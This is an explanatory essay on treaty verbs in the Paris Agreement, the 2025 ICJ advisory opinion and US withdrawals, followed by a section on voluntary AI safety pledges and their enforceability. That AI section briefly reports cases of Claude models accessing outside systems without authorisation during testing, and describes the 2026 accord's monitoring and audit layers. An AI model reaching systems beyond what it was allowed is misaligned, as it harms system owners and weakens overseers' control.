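Even on that reading, the Americans had some reason to worry about "continue". Wirth notes that the 2025 target may already have been close to the most that existing laws could deliver. The World Resources Institute had found those laws sufficient to meet the target, while the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES) had found that they fell short. A permanent duty to set targets might have led to a target that only Congress could implement. But the duty would not have fixed the level of later targets, so a president could have chosen one that existing laws could deliver.

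If Obama had accepted "shall" and been wrong about the law, probably no one could have undone it in court. Bodansky's 2015 report notes that courts had refused to decide disputes over how the United States joins or leaves agreements because they considered these disputes political questions. The Supreme Court had recently become more willing to hear cases about foreign affairs, but a challenger would also have had to show a personal injury. Under international law, the United States would have remained bound even if the president had acted unconstitutionally, unless the violation was "manifest", which Bodansky thinks is almost impossible to show.

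The administration still had reasons to be careful. Under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, officials must write a memorandum identifying the legal authority for an agreement before the United States joins it. Wirth considers this check important because courts can review an agreement only after it binds the country. Werksman, who argued with the Americans for years from the European side, admits that nobody fully understood the limits of the president's power, and thinks the administration wanted "a comfortable legal buffer".

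The United States also strengthened its negotiating position by taking a strict view of its own law. *Foreign Relations Law as a Bargaining Tool*, which uses the Paris talks as its case study, describes how a government can win concessions by warning that a domestic veto would keep it out of an agreement. The warning has to be credible, as the American one was after Kyoto. The Americans could have gained this leverage without bluffing, and other delegations had no practical way to test their claim on the last afternoon of the conference.

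### The objection about China

The United States would still have objected to differentiation even if Obama's lawyers had approved "shall". According to Werksman, it could not politically accept an agreement that bound it more tightly than developing countries, "particularly China". The EU and the other industrialised countries had the same problem. The correction gave both sentences of Article 4.4 the same verb, "should". They still recommend different things to rich and poor countries, but neither creates a new legal duty.

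This objection was more political than legal, though it also had the support of the Senate, whose Byrd–Hagel resolution had made cuts by developing countries a condition of any deal.

The United States did not apply the principle everywhere. It could evidently accept a legal division between countries over reporting, but not over emissions. Under Article 13.9, developed countries "shall" report on the financial and technical support they give, while other countries that give support "should" (Centre for International Law, *2015 Paris Agreement*, 2015). The Americans had refused the same division of verbs in Article 4.4. Bodansky counts such reporting as the only new financial obligation on developed countries.

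### What the treaty requires with "should"

The correction left a fair number of binding duties in place. Rajamani arranges the treaty's provisions on a spectrum from hard obligations through soft obligations to non-obligations, and warns that the categories blur into each other. Bodansky's categories give similar results for most of the provisions on emissions:

| Provision | Wording | Legal character |
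|---|---|---|
| Art. 4.2, first sentence | each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs | hard obligation |
| Art. 4.2, second sentence | parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving their NDCs' objectives | obligation of conduct, with some dispute about whom it binds |
| Art. 4.8 | all parties "shall" provide the information needed to understand their NDCs | legal obligation |
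| Art. 4.9 | each party "shall" communicate an NDC every five years | hard obligation |
| Art. 4.13 | parties "shall account for" their NDCs and avoid double counting | legal obligation |
| Art. 13.7 | each party "shall regularly provide" an emissions inventory and information on its progress | hard obligation |
| Art. 4.3 | each new NDC "will represent a progression" | soft obligation (Rajamani) or expectation (Bodansky) |
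| Art. 4.4 | developed countries "should continue taking the lead" | soft obligation or recommendation |
| Art. 7.2 | parties "recognize that adaptation is a global challenge" | non-obligation |

Most of the binding duties require a country to produce a plan, explain it, renew it and report on it. In Article 4, only the second sentence of Article 4.2 requires every country to do something about its emissions, and the negotiators argued over its verb for much longer than they argued over "shall".

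Some countries wanted every party to have a duty to "achieve" its plan, an obligation of result like the one in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States, China and India all opposed it. The EU then proposed a duty to "implement" the plan. Bodansky classes this as an obligation of conduct, since a country could implement everything in its plan and still miss the target if, say, its economy grew faster than expected. The Americans did not think the difference was big enough, because their plan consisted of a target that was not in American law, and a duty to implement it would have raised the same question about Congress. The parties settled on "pursue".

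Lawyers disagree about how much is left. Bodansky gives four reasons why the sentence doesn't oblige each country to implement or achieve its NDC:

- Countries only have to "pursue" measures.
- A similar phrase with "aim" in the 1992 convention is generally thought to have created no legal duty.
- The subject is "Parties", which may mean all of them together, where the first sentence has "Each Party".
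- The aim is to achieve the plan's "objectives", whatever those are, and not its specific content.

Rajamani answers the third of these. The second sentence follows from the first, which is about each party's own plan, so "Parties" is probably just a general term for them. Werksman agrees that each country has to take identifiable steps towards its contribution.

The disagreement matters when a country submits a plan and then does nothing to carry it out. Rajamani and Werksman would say the country has broken the treaty, while on Bodansky's reading it might have an excuse. The first view fits the text better, because it is hard to see how the parties could collectively pursue "domestic" measures towards 190 separate plans. The International Court of Justice also discussed these duties in its 2025 advisory opinion.

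Nobody in this debate thinks a country has to keep any particular policy. C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a brief with contributions from Bodansky and the former State Department lawyer Susan Biniaz, argued that the United States could withdraw its Clean Power Plan without violating international law. The plan was Obama's rule for cutting power-plant emissions by 32% by 2030, and a large part of the American effort to meet the country's target.

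### What "shall" would have added

If Article 4.4 had said "shall", a developed country's NDC would have had to contain an absolute target for the whole economy. The sentence would have moved most of the way to the hard end of Rajamani's spectrum, since it would have been both mandatory and fairly precise. It would still have applied to "developed country Parties", a group that the treaty doesn't define.

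The duty would have been easy to check and not very hard to meet. Each country would still have set its own target, so a 1% target would have satisfied the wording. A country that missed its target would have been judged only on its efforts, under Article 4.2. Americans could not have sued their government for missing the target either, since Bodansky did not expect any Paris agreement to be self-executing in American courts.

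The plan the United States had already submitted would have complied with "shall", but the country would have lost the freedom to submit a different kind of plan later.

Suppose a developed country does this. Its first NDC had an absolute target, but its second promises to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 30% in ten years. Such an intensity target doesn't limit total emissions, which also depend on how fast the economy grows:

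- If GDP grows by 2% a year, it will be about 22% larger after ten years. Total emissions will be 0.70 × 1.22 = 0.85 of their old level, a fall of about 15%.
- If GDP grows by 4% a year, it will be about 48% larger. Total emissions will be 0.70 × 1.48 = 1.04 of their old level, so they will have risen by about 4% although the country has met its target.

Under either wording, the country has prepared and communicated an NDC, as Article 4.2 requires. The legal arguments differ after that.

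| | With "shall" | With "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Other parties' case | The country has broken Article 4.4, because its target is not absolute | The country has ignored a recommendation, and its new plan is arguably not a "progression" under Article 4.3 |
| The country's reply | The duty falls on developed countries as a group, or it is not a "developed" country | It may choose its own type of target, and it judges its own progression |
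| Likely result | A breach, unless one of these replies succeeds | No breach of Article 4.4 |

The replies in the "shall" column have some basis. Bodansky observes that a plural subject usually suggests a collective duty, although the drafters weren't consistent about it. But a country that had called itself developed for decades would have trouble denying that status now, and a collective duty would bind countries very little if any one of them could leave it to the others.

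With "should", the other parties would have a good political argument, because Article 4.4 encourages even developing countries to move towards economy-wide targets over time, and this country would be moving away from one. They could also support it with numbers, because the country would still have to publish its emissions inventory and explain its plan under provisions that use "shall".

The other parties would have much the same practical options under either wording. Experts review each country's reports, but their mandate under Article 13 is to consider whether the country is implementing and achieving the NDC it chose. Governments can question the country in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". The treaty's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Article 24 borrows the dispute procedure of the 1992 convention, under which a case can go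 to the International Court of Justice only if both countries have accepted the court's jurisdiction for such disputes. Otherwise they can negotiate, or ask for a conciliation commission that makes recommendations.

With "shall", though, the other parties could call the plan illegal. Bodansky thinks that governments take legal commitments more seriously than political ones and judge each other's breaches more harshly, so the accusation would hurt the country more. It would also give the plan's domestic opponents a stronger argument. These effects are real but hard to measure, and Bodansky concedes that empirical studies have not settled how much legal force changes what states do.

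### What the developing countries lost

The strongest complaint about "should" is that it removed the heavier legal duty for rich countries that many developing countries had demanded from the start. After the correction, the countries that had grown rich while emitting the most had no special duty to set emission targets, because of the domestic politics of one of them. Werksman, who defends the compromise, asks whether the agreement was "an expedient fudge" to accommodate "the constitutional dysfunction of one country".

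"Shall" would probably have kept the United States out of the agreement, and stronger wording would have been worth less without American participation. The Kyoto Protocol's binding targets covered countries with only about a quarter of the world's emissions. Werksman considered an agreement that excluded the Americans in advance "unthinkable", even though accommodating them weakened the legal character of every country's contribution.

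This reply depends on the administration's view of what it could accept, which was probably too cautious legally. But Kerry had told Fabius that Obama would not support the agreement with "shall" in it, and the objection about China did not depend on the legal analysis. By insisting on "shall", the other governments would have taken a large risk to secure a duty that did not set the level of anyone's target or require anyone to reach it. The developing countries mostly lost the legal recognition of a principle, and it is much less certain that they lost actual emission cuts.

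Wirth identifies a different drawback of the United States' preference for non-binding promises, which is that a later president could drop them more easily. The country has since withdrawn from the agreement twice, so the warning was fair, but it is not a good argument for "shall" in Article 4.4. Any party can leave the treaty by giving a year's notice once it has been a member for three years, and Bodansky had pointed out before Paris that an American president can in practice end the country's participation in an agreement however it joined.

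## How have courts and governments read the Paris wording since?

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave a partial answer to the lawyers who disagreed about the verbs in Article 4. The UN General Assembly had asked the court what international law requires states to do about climate change, and the judges replied with a unanimous advisory opinion, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). They read "shall" as a duty and also found duties in Article 4.3, where the verb is "will". They quoted the "should" in Article 4.4 without calling it an obligation.

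An advisory opinion does not bind states. Lang and Koecke's *Rising to the Occasion* counts this as an advantage, because the stakes for the Court were lower than in a binding case between governments. But the treaty itself is binding, so a government that rejects the Court's interpretation has to offer a better one. National courts have already begun to cite the opinion.

### "Shall"

The Court treated "shall" much as the drafting manuals do. In paragraph 202, on the 1992 climate convention, it took "the use of the word 'shall'" as one sign that governments meant to create legal duties. It then checked this reading against the context, the treaty's purpose and what governments had done since.

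The judges disagreed with Bodansky on Article 4.2. He had suggested that the duty to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" might fall on all the parties together, but they found that both sentences of the article create obligations "which must be performed by parties individually" (paragraph 234). A country doesn't have to meet its target, but it must take measures "reasonably capable" of achieving it (paragraph 253), so a country that submits a plan and then does nothing is in breach.

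| Article | Wording | The Court's reading | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" | obligation of conduct for each party | 251–254 |
| 4.3 | each new NDC "will represent a progression" | "prescriptive"; NDCs must become more demanding | 240–241 |
| 4.4 | developed countries "should continue taking the lead" | quoted, but not called a duty | 248 |
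| 7.4 | parties "recognize" that the need for adaptation is significant | no legal duty | 255 |
| 7.9 | each party "shall, as appropriate," plan for adaptation | legal duty | 256–258 |
| 9.1 | developed countries "shall provide financial resources" | legal duty, at a level that allows for achieving the treaty's goals | 264–265 |

The Court left governments less discretion under the agreement's loose wording than they may have expected. "As appropriate" in Article 7.9 lets each country choose its own measures, but the Court still expects countries to make their best efforts. Article 9.1 doesn't specify an amount of money, but the Court found that developed countries aren't free to give whatever amount they like.

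### "Will"

In paragraph 240 the Court rejected some governments' argument that Article 4.3 was only an exhortation. It said the article is "not to be read as merely hortatory" and that "will" is "used here in a prescriptive sense". Each new climate plan must therefore be more demanding than the last and able to contribute adequately to reaching the treaty's temperature goal. A country has to "do its utmost" in preparing each plan.

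The judges did not treat every "will" this way. Article 2.2 says that the agreement "will be implemented to reflect equity", and in paragraph 226 they found only that this "generates an expectation". They read Article 4.3 differently mostly because of the provisions around it. Countries have to explain their plans and account for them, and in paragraph 244 the Court reasoned that these duties would be "meaningless" if a plan could contain anything. "Meaningless" goes a bit too far, since publishing even a weak plan lets other countries criticise it.

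Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* (2026), describes the Court as reading "a 'shall' into a 'will'" in Article 4.3, and finds its logic here less appealing than its motive. Article 4 has "shall" in eleven of its nineteen paragraphs, "should" in three and "will" in three, and Rajamani argues that the negotiators chose each verb deliberately. The other two uses of "will" are plain predictions, such as that emissions "will take longer" to peak in developing countries. Rajamani therefore reads Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation but no obligation, despite having acted as counsel for Vanuatu, whose diplomacy set the proceedings in motion.

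The comparison with the other two sentences isn't decisive. They predict what will happen to developing countries, whereas Article 4.3 describes what each party will do, and "will" sounds more like a promise there. The drafting history is a better argument. Rajamani reported in 2016 that the negotiators considered "shall" for Article 4.3 and rejected it, and the Court never mentions this in its paragraphs on the content of climate plans.

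The new reading of "will" also affects Article 4.4. The developed country in the earlier example, which replaces its absolute target with an intensity target, could previously answer that "should" left it free to choose the type of target, and that it judged its own progress. It can still say that it is free to choose the type, but its claim to judge its own progress is now much weaker, because the Court thinks there is an outside standard for progression. So the Americans kept Article 4.4 from requiring absolute targets, but a country that gives one up may now have a legal problem under Article 4.3.

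### "Should"

In paragraph 248, the Court explained why it would judge some countries' plans more strictly than others. The standard depends partly on a country's past emissions and level of development, and the Court cited Article 4.4 as confirmation. It added that the duty to prepare an adequate plan applies to every party, rich or poor.

"Should" may therefore matter legally even though it creates no duty. A critic couldn't accuse a developed country of breaching Article 4.4, but could cite the article as evidence of how much such a country should do under the treaty, and then argue that the country's plan falls short of the "highest possible ambition" in Article 4.3. The Court didn't spell out this argument, and no government has yet had to answer it before the Court.

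Article 5 says that parties "should" conserve forests and other stores of carbon. Paragraph 232 similarly treats this as reinforcing obligations that already existed under the 1992 convention.

### How later decisions changed the treaty's meaning

The governments that joined the Paris Agreement meet every year and adopt decisions, most of which have no binding force of their own. In paragraph 184, the Court described two ways these decisions can still have legal effects. The treaty may require countries to follow a decision, as Article 4.8 does for the information that accompanies a climate plan. A decision may also record an agreement among the parties about what the treaty means, and judges must then take that agreement into account.

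The second of these greatly affected the temperature goal. Article 2 aims to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2021 the parties "resolve[d]" to pursue those efforts, and in 2023 they encouraged each other to adopt targets aligned with 1.5°C. The Court concluded from these two decisions, in paragraph 224, that 1.5°C was now "the parties' agreed primary temperature goal". It then used that goal to decide what an adequate climate plan must contain.

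Neither "resolve" nor "encourage" expresses an obligation, and the governments that agreed to these words probably didn't think they were changing the legal standard for their own plans. Rajamani supports a stronger 1.5°C goal on scientific grounds but finds this argument for it weak, because both decisions also reaffirm the full range in Article 2. The 2023 paragraph that the Court quoted begins by reaffirming Article 4.4 and the principle that countries determine their own contributions. Judges who rely on the encouragement in that paragraph should at least explain how they interpret those opening words. At the next conference after the opinion, in Belém in November 2025, governments reaffirmed the whole range again. Rajamani suggests this was "at worst" a rejection of the Court's view and "at best" deliberate indifference to it.

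### Stronger duties, unchanged review

Rajamani's overall assessment is that the Court strengthened the duties on emissions in content, language and precision, but that the treaty's review system can't make use of the change. The rules for that system let nobody judge whether a plan is good enough:

- A country explains how it "considers" its own plan fair and ambitious.
- Expert reviewers "shall not" examine whether the plan is adequate.
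- The compliance committee can act if a plan is missing, but may not address its content.
- The global stocktake, a review held every five years, measures only collective progress.

The second rule shows how "shall" can weaken a treaty, since the rule forbids the assessment that the Court's standards would need. Governments could change these rules without amending the treaty's verbs, but after more than a decade of discussion they still have not agreed on what features a climate plan should have.

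By April 2025, the committee had used its power to open proceedings against 171 parties, most of the treaty's membership, for failing to submit a plan on time.

### Did the Court spoil a useful compromise?

Biniaz, who was the State Department's lead climate lawyer in Paris, worries about what courts do with negotiated wording. In September 2025, she and Bodansky asked in the title of a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, whether the opinion throws a wrench into the "negotiator's toolbox". Lang and Koecke quote their concern that it may have "unintended chilling effects on the conduct of global climate diplomacy".

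In the negotiations over Article 4.3, some governments wanted "shall", others would not accept it, and "will" let both sides sign. Ten years later the Court gave the first group most of what it had wanted. A delegation that expects a similar reading next time has a reason to refuse the compromise word too, or to demand an explicit statement that the sentence creates no obligation. The use of conference decisions creates the same problem, because even "encourages" may now seem risky to a cautious government lawyer.

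Other lawyers welcome the opinion. Le Moli, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement*, thinks the Court's interpretation better reflects the treaty's spirit. Lang and Koecke doubt that courts should stay silent on the most urgent problem of the time. *A tool for turbulent times?*, a commentary from the German research institute IDOS, describes the opinion as a tool for diplomacy, not a substitute for it. These are good reasons for the Court to interpret the treaty, but they don't really answer the narrower complaint that negotiators need some words whose legal force stays low.

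There is little evidence so far that the opinion has changed diplomacy in either direction. The Belém decisions don't refer to it and only "encourage" countries to align their plans with net-zero emissions around mid-century. According to Rajamani, only small island states, such as Vanuatu and Tuvalu, have mentioned the opinion in their recent plans. Tabak's *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* found in April 2026 that concrete policy advances "have been limited".

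### What developed countries did without a duty

Developed countries have mostly done what Article 4.4 recommends. For 2030, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels, Japan by 46% from 2013 levels and the United States, under President Biden, by 50–52% from 2005 levels. All three are absolute targets for the whole economy. Türkiye is a partial exception. The 1992 convention lists it among the industrialised countries, but it considers itself a developing country. Its 2023 plan promised a 41% cut from projected emissions, which still allowed emissions to grow.

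China has moved toward the type of target that the second sentence of Article 4.4 encourages, although Biniaz has published a critique of its 2025 plan. China's earlier plans relied mainly on emissions per unit of GDP, but in 2025 it announced an economy-wide cut of 7–10% from peak levels by 2035.

The word "should" explains little of this, since most developed countries already had absolute targets under the non-binding Cancún Agreements and nothing in Paris gave them a reason to stop. Still, they have followed this recommendation better than the parties have met their legal duty to submit plans by the deadline, because continuing an existing practice is easier than finishing a politically difficult document on time. Rajamani notes that the vast majority of targets for 2035 are not compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Using "shall" in Article 4.4 would not have fixed that.

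### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, but the treaty's waiting period delayed it until 4 November 2020. President Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a party again 30 days later, after 107 days outside. Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and the United Nations' official notification to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025), set the exit for 27 January 2026. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) notes that no other country has left the agreement twice.

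The wording of Article 4.4 had little to do with either exit. In an early 2026 podcast from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, Biniaz recalls that some officials in the first Trump administration wanted to stay in the agreement and change the American target to suit their policies. The treaty's design made this easy, and "should" would have let them change the type of target too, but Trump left anyway. Flexible wording can help a reluctant government stay in an agreement, but it does little to keep in a government that objects to the agreement as a whole.

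On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The United States gave formal notice on 27 February and will leave the convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* describes the United States as the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the convention.

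This withdrawal supports Bodansky's point that a president can end the country's participation in an agreement regardless of how it joined. The Senate had approved the 1992 convention with very little opposition, but Trump still withdrew from it on his own authority. Biniaz thinks the president probably has this power, although the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

The American insistence on "should" mattered more when the United States rejoined. Biden could do so within weeks because the Paris Agreement had never needed a Senate vote. Biniaz has heard that the speed annoyed people in the present administration. She suspects it was one motive for leaving the convention as well, since only parties to the convention can be parties to the Paris Agreement. Leaving the convention also weakens the argument that let Obama accept Paris without a new Senate vote, which relied partly on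 the Senate's consent to the convention.

A future president would need about four months to rejoin both treaties under international law: 90 days for the convention and 30 more for Paris. American law is the harder part. Biniaz sees three routes: a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, an ordinary act of Congress, or reliance on the Senate's 1992 consent, which never expired. The law professor Jean Galbraith has developed the last argument at length. It is plausible because the Senate's consent permits a president to join a treaty but doesn't oblige them to, though no president has yet used this argument to rejoin the convention. Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*, however, warns that this exit "may be lasting".

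Biniaz still defends the Paris bargain. She argues that binding, negotiated targets would have kept out both the United States and China, and that the world was heading for nearly four degrees of warming before the agreement. She also accepts that the United States has lost credibility, and expects other governments to be warier of an American return in 2029 than they were in 2021. According to Nieuws.nl's *VN-rapport* (2026), the UN Environment Programme concluded in October 2026 that the American departure threatens to cause substantially more warming worldwide. The other parties accepted weaker wording partly to include the United States, which has now left.

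In the Court's view, withdrawal doesn't release the United States from every legal duty. The United States had argued that the climate treaties displace other rules of international law. The judges rejected this and held that all states have a customary duty, independent of any treaty, to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state outside the treaties has to show that its policies meet that duty. Other governments can therefore still accuse the United States of breaking the law, but they can't bring the accusation before the Court unless the United States has consented to its jurisdiction.

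## What do the voluntary AI safety pledges say, and can anyone enforce them?

The verbs in the Paris Agreement matter because it is a treaty. The main AI safety pledges are voluntary, so no court will order a company to carry one out just because its chief executive signed it. But a company that breaks a pledge may have deceived its customers or investors, which is illegal. Whether it has depends a good deal on the pledge's wording.

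Governments have obtained three important pledges from the leading developers. The Biden White House announced the first in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced the second, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. President Trump and six companies signed the third on 29 September 2026.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
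|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 16 at the summit, 4 later | 6 |
| End date | when regulations on the same issues come into force | none | none |
| Legal effect | voluntary, alongside existing laws | "voluntary commitments" | promised whether or not the law requires it |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The Seoul signatories were more international and included Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Only American companies signed the 2026 pledge. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not.

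### Where the verbs fall

The companies mostly use the word "commit," which expresses a promise but is not statutory language. They use "will" for many of the details and "should" for some others.

| | "commit to" | "will" | "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | red-teaming; reports on major new models | treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property | what the reports include |
| Seoul | not developing or deploying a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below a threshold | assess risks; set thresholds; explain safeguards | consider outside evaluations; take advice on thresholds; share sensitive details with governments |
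| 2026 | all four layers of control | a prediction that the layers will give the public confidence | the four layers, in one news report's paraphrase |

(Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.)

The first two pledges tend to use "should" for the parts that would let outsiders check the rest. A company that published a report with little detail in 2023, or kept its test results from its government after Seoul, would have ignored a recommendation without breaking its main promise.

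### The 2023 pledge and its scope

The 2023 pledge contains broad qualifiers. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and agree to work with others "as appropriate" on ways to label AI-generated content. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had broken the first commitment unless it abolished those teams.

The most important change to the pledge was to the models it covered, not to its verbs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July version covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier whose examples included GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model made by "the company making the commitment".

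Suppose a company is a year behind its competitors, and its next model will be its best so far but still weaker than theirs. If "current" means the frontier on the day of release, the September pledge covers the model but the July pledge does not. Under both versions, the company could release a cheaper model that is weaker than its own best without testing it. Even "shall" would not change this, because the commitments would not apply to that model.

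The end date is vague too. The companies "intend" to follow the pledge until regulations cover the same issues, but they don't specify which country's regulations count or how much of the pledge they must cover. A company could now argue that European or Californian law has replaced part of the pledge. Wang and colleagues note that President Trump did not undo the companies' commitments when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

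### The strongest sentence, from Seoul

In Seoul the companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly. Lawyers argued over the same verb in the UN Charter in *Medellín*, but it has no legal force here because the companies describe the commitments as voluntary in the same sentence.

The strongest promise in any of the three pledges is a prohibition. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. The sentence makes clear who must comply and what they must not do, without the qualifier "as appropriate", so a legislator could copy it into a statute with few changes.

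However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Countries choose the content of their Paris climate plans in much the same way. A company with a very high threshold for unacceptable risk could keep the Seoul promise without ever cancelling a model.

The pledge did lead companies to publish their thresholds. After the Seoul summit, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Such policies existed before the summit. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the concept in 2023, dates the first one to September of that year in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR found that three of the policies "express intentions to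 explore accountability mechanisms", such as oversight by boards or third parties, which does not commit the companies to adopting any.

### What six companies signed in 2026

Reports differ on the name of the 2026 document. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes it at length, its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) also uses that name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The first name is best treated as the document's title and the second as the White House's name for it.

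Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump also signed, which makes seven signatures. Some lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, but this is the same signatory, since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and Elon Musk signed for it. Reporters disagree about whether the accord has one page or two. The second page has the signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

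The companies promise four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developer wants, and to ensure that it does not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
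4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone else and make sure that problems are fixed.

(In Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the quotation in the first item is missing two letters, so that the companies have to stop their models from hacking "in intended ways".)

The first layer responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

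The weakest words in the accord are probably "operating as intended", the standard the auditor applies to controls, monitoring and detection that the company itself designs. A company with poor controls that work as planned could pass the audit, just as a weak climate plan can get through a Paris review. The four layers also don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings.

News reports give different verbs for the layers. Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish them, while webindia123 uses "must" and "mandates", and neither puts the verb in quotation marks. With either verb, the accord is a promise by the six companies, because webindia123 quotes the signatories as adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Without that addition, "companies should have an auditor" would only be an opinion about good practice.

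The same passage is the closest the accord comes to stating its legal effect. The companies write that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they are committed "regardless of whether this is required". They evidently didn't think signing created a legal requirement.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no settled legal meaning. In practice, a company that breaks the accord should expect criticism but not a penalty. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it.

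A promise like this can still work if somebody keeps checking whether it is being kept, as happened at the Helsinki review conferences. Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but these are the same companies that made the promises. They have little reason to embarrass each other, except perhaps when a competitor's carelessness could bring regulation on all of them.

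Two of the signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks the accord is not enough and told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers.

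The accord initially had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the companies and agreed on deadlines for the "four central goals of its nonbinding accord", a phrase Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes from Semafor. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January dates for board reviews. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is still no penalty for missing the deadlines.

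The deadlines are useful because they make the promise more precise, though no more binding. A company without an auditor in October could say it was working on getting one, but in January anyone will be able to ask for the auditor's name.

### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues examined whether the 16 signatories had done what they promised in 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split one commitment into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

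For each of the 480 combinations of company and question, they looked for evidence in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They collected these by hand, then ran a standard query through Perplexity, an AI search tool, to find more. A company scored 1 if its documents were enough to show that it had done what the question described, and 0 if they were not or the search found nothing.

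| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, but these are largely the same companies, so the two effects are hard to separate.

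Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on securing model weights. The exceptions were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scoring method works worst here, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of how they stop thieves and disloyal employees. Some of the eleven also mostly don't develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them.

An average of 53% therefore doesn't mean that companies broke almost half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept the others in private. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off. Some scores could be too high, since the researchers didn't check the companies' own accounts against outside sources. A company that scored 1 may already have been doing the same thing before it signed.

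The study does establish that the public often can't tell whether a company has kept its word. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge, which had no monitoring system. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report after six months.

The 2026 accord does better on the first of these, at least since it gained deadlines, but less well on the last. An auditor will check the controls, which the 2023 pledge did not require anyone outside the companies to do. But the public may have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found.

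### Would a stronger verb change anything?

As with the Copenhagen Accord, writing "shall" in every line of the 2026 accord would not have turned it into law. But the verbs in a voluntary pledge can still matter, because the law has general rules against misleading people, and those rules depend heavily on what a company has told them.

Suppose a company releases a model that it never tested for dangerous capabilities. Its position would depend on what it had published beforehand:

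| Published sentence | What a critic could argue |
|---|---|
| "We test every new model before release." | The statement is false. |
| "We will test every new model before release." | The company broke a promise, and misled anyone who read it after the company had stopped testing. |
| "We aim to test every new model before release." | The company had no such aim, which is hard to prove. |
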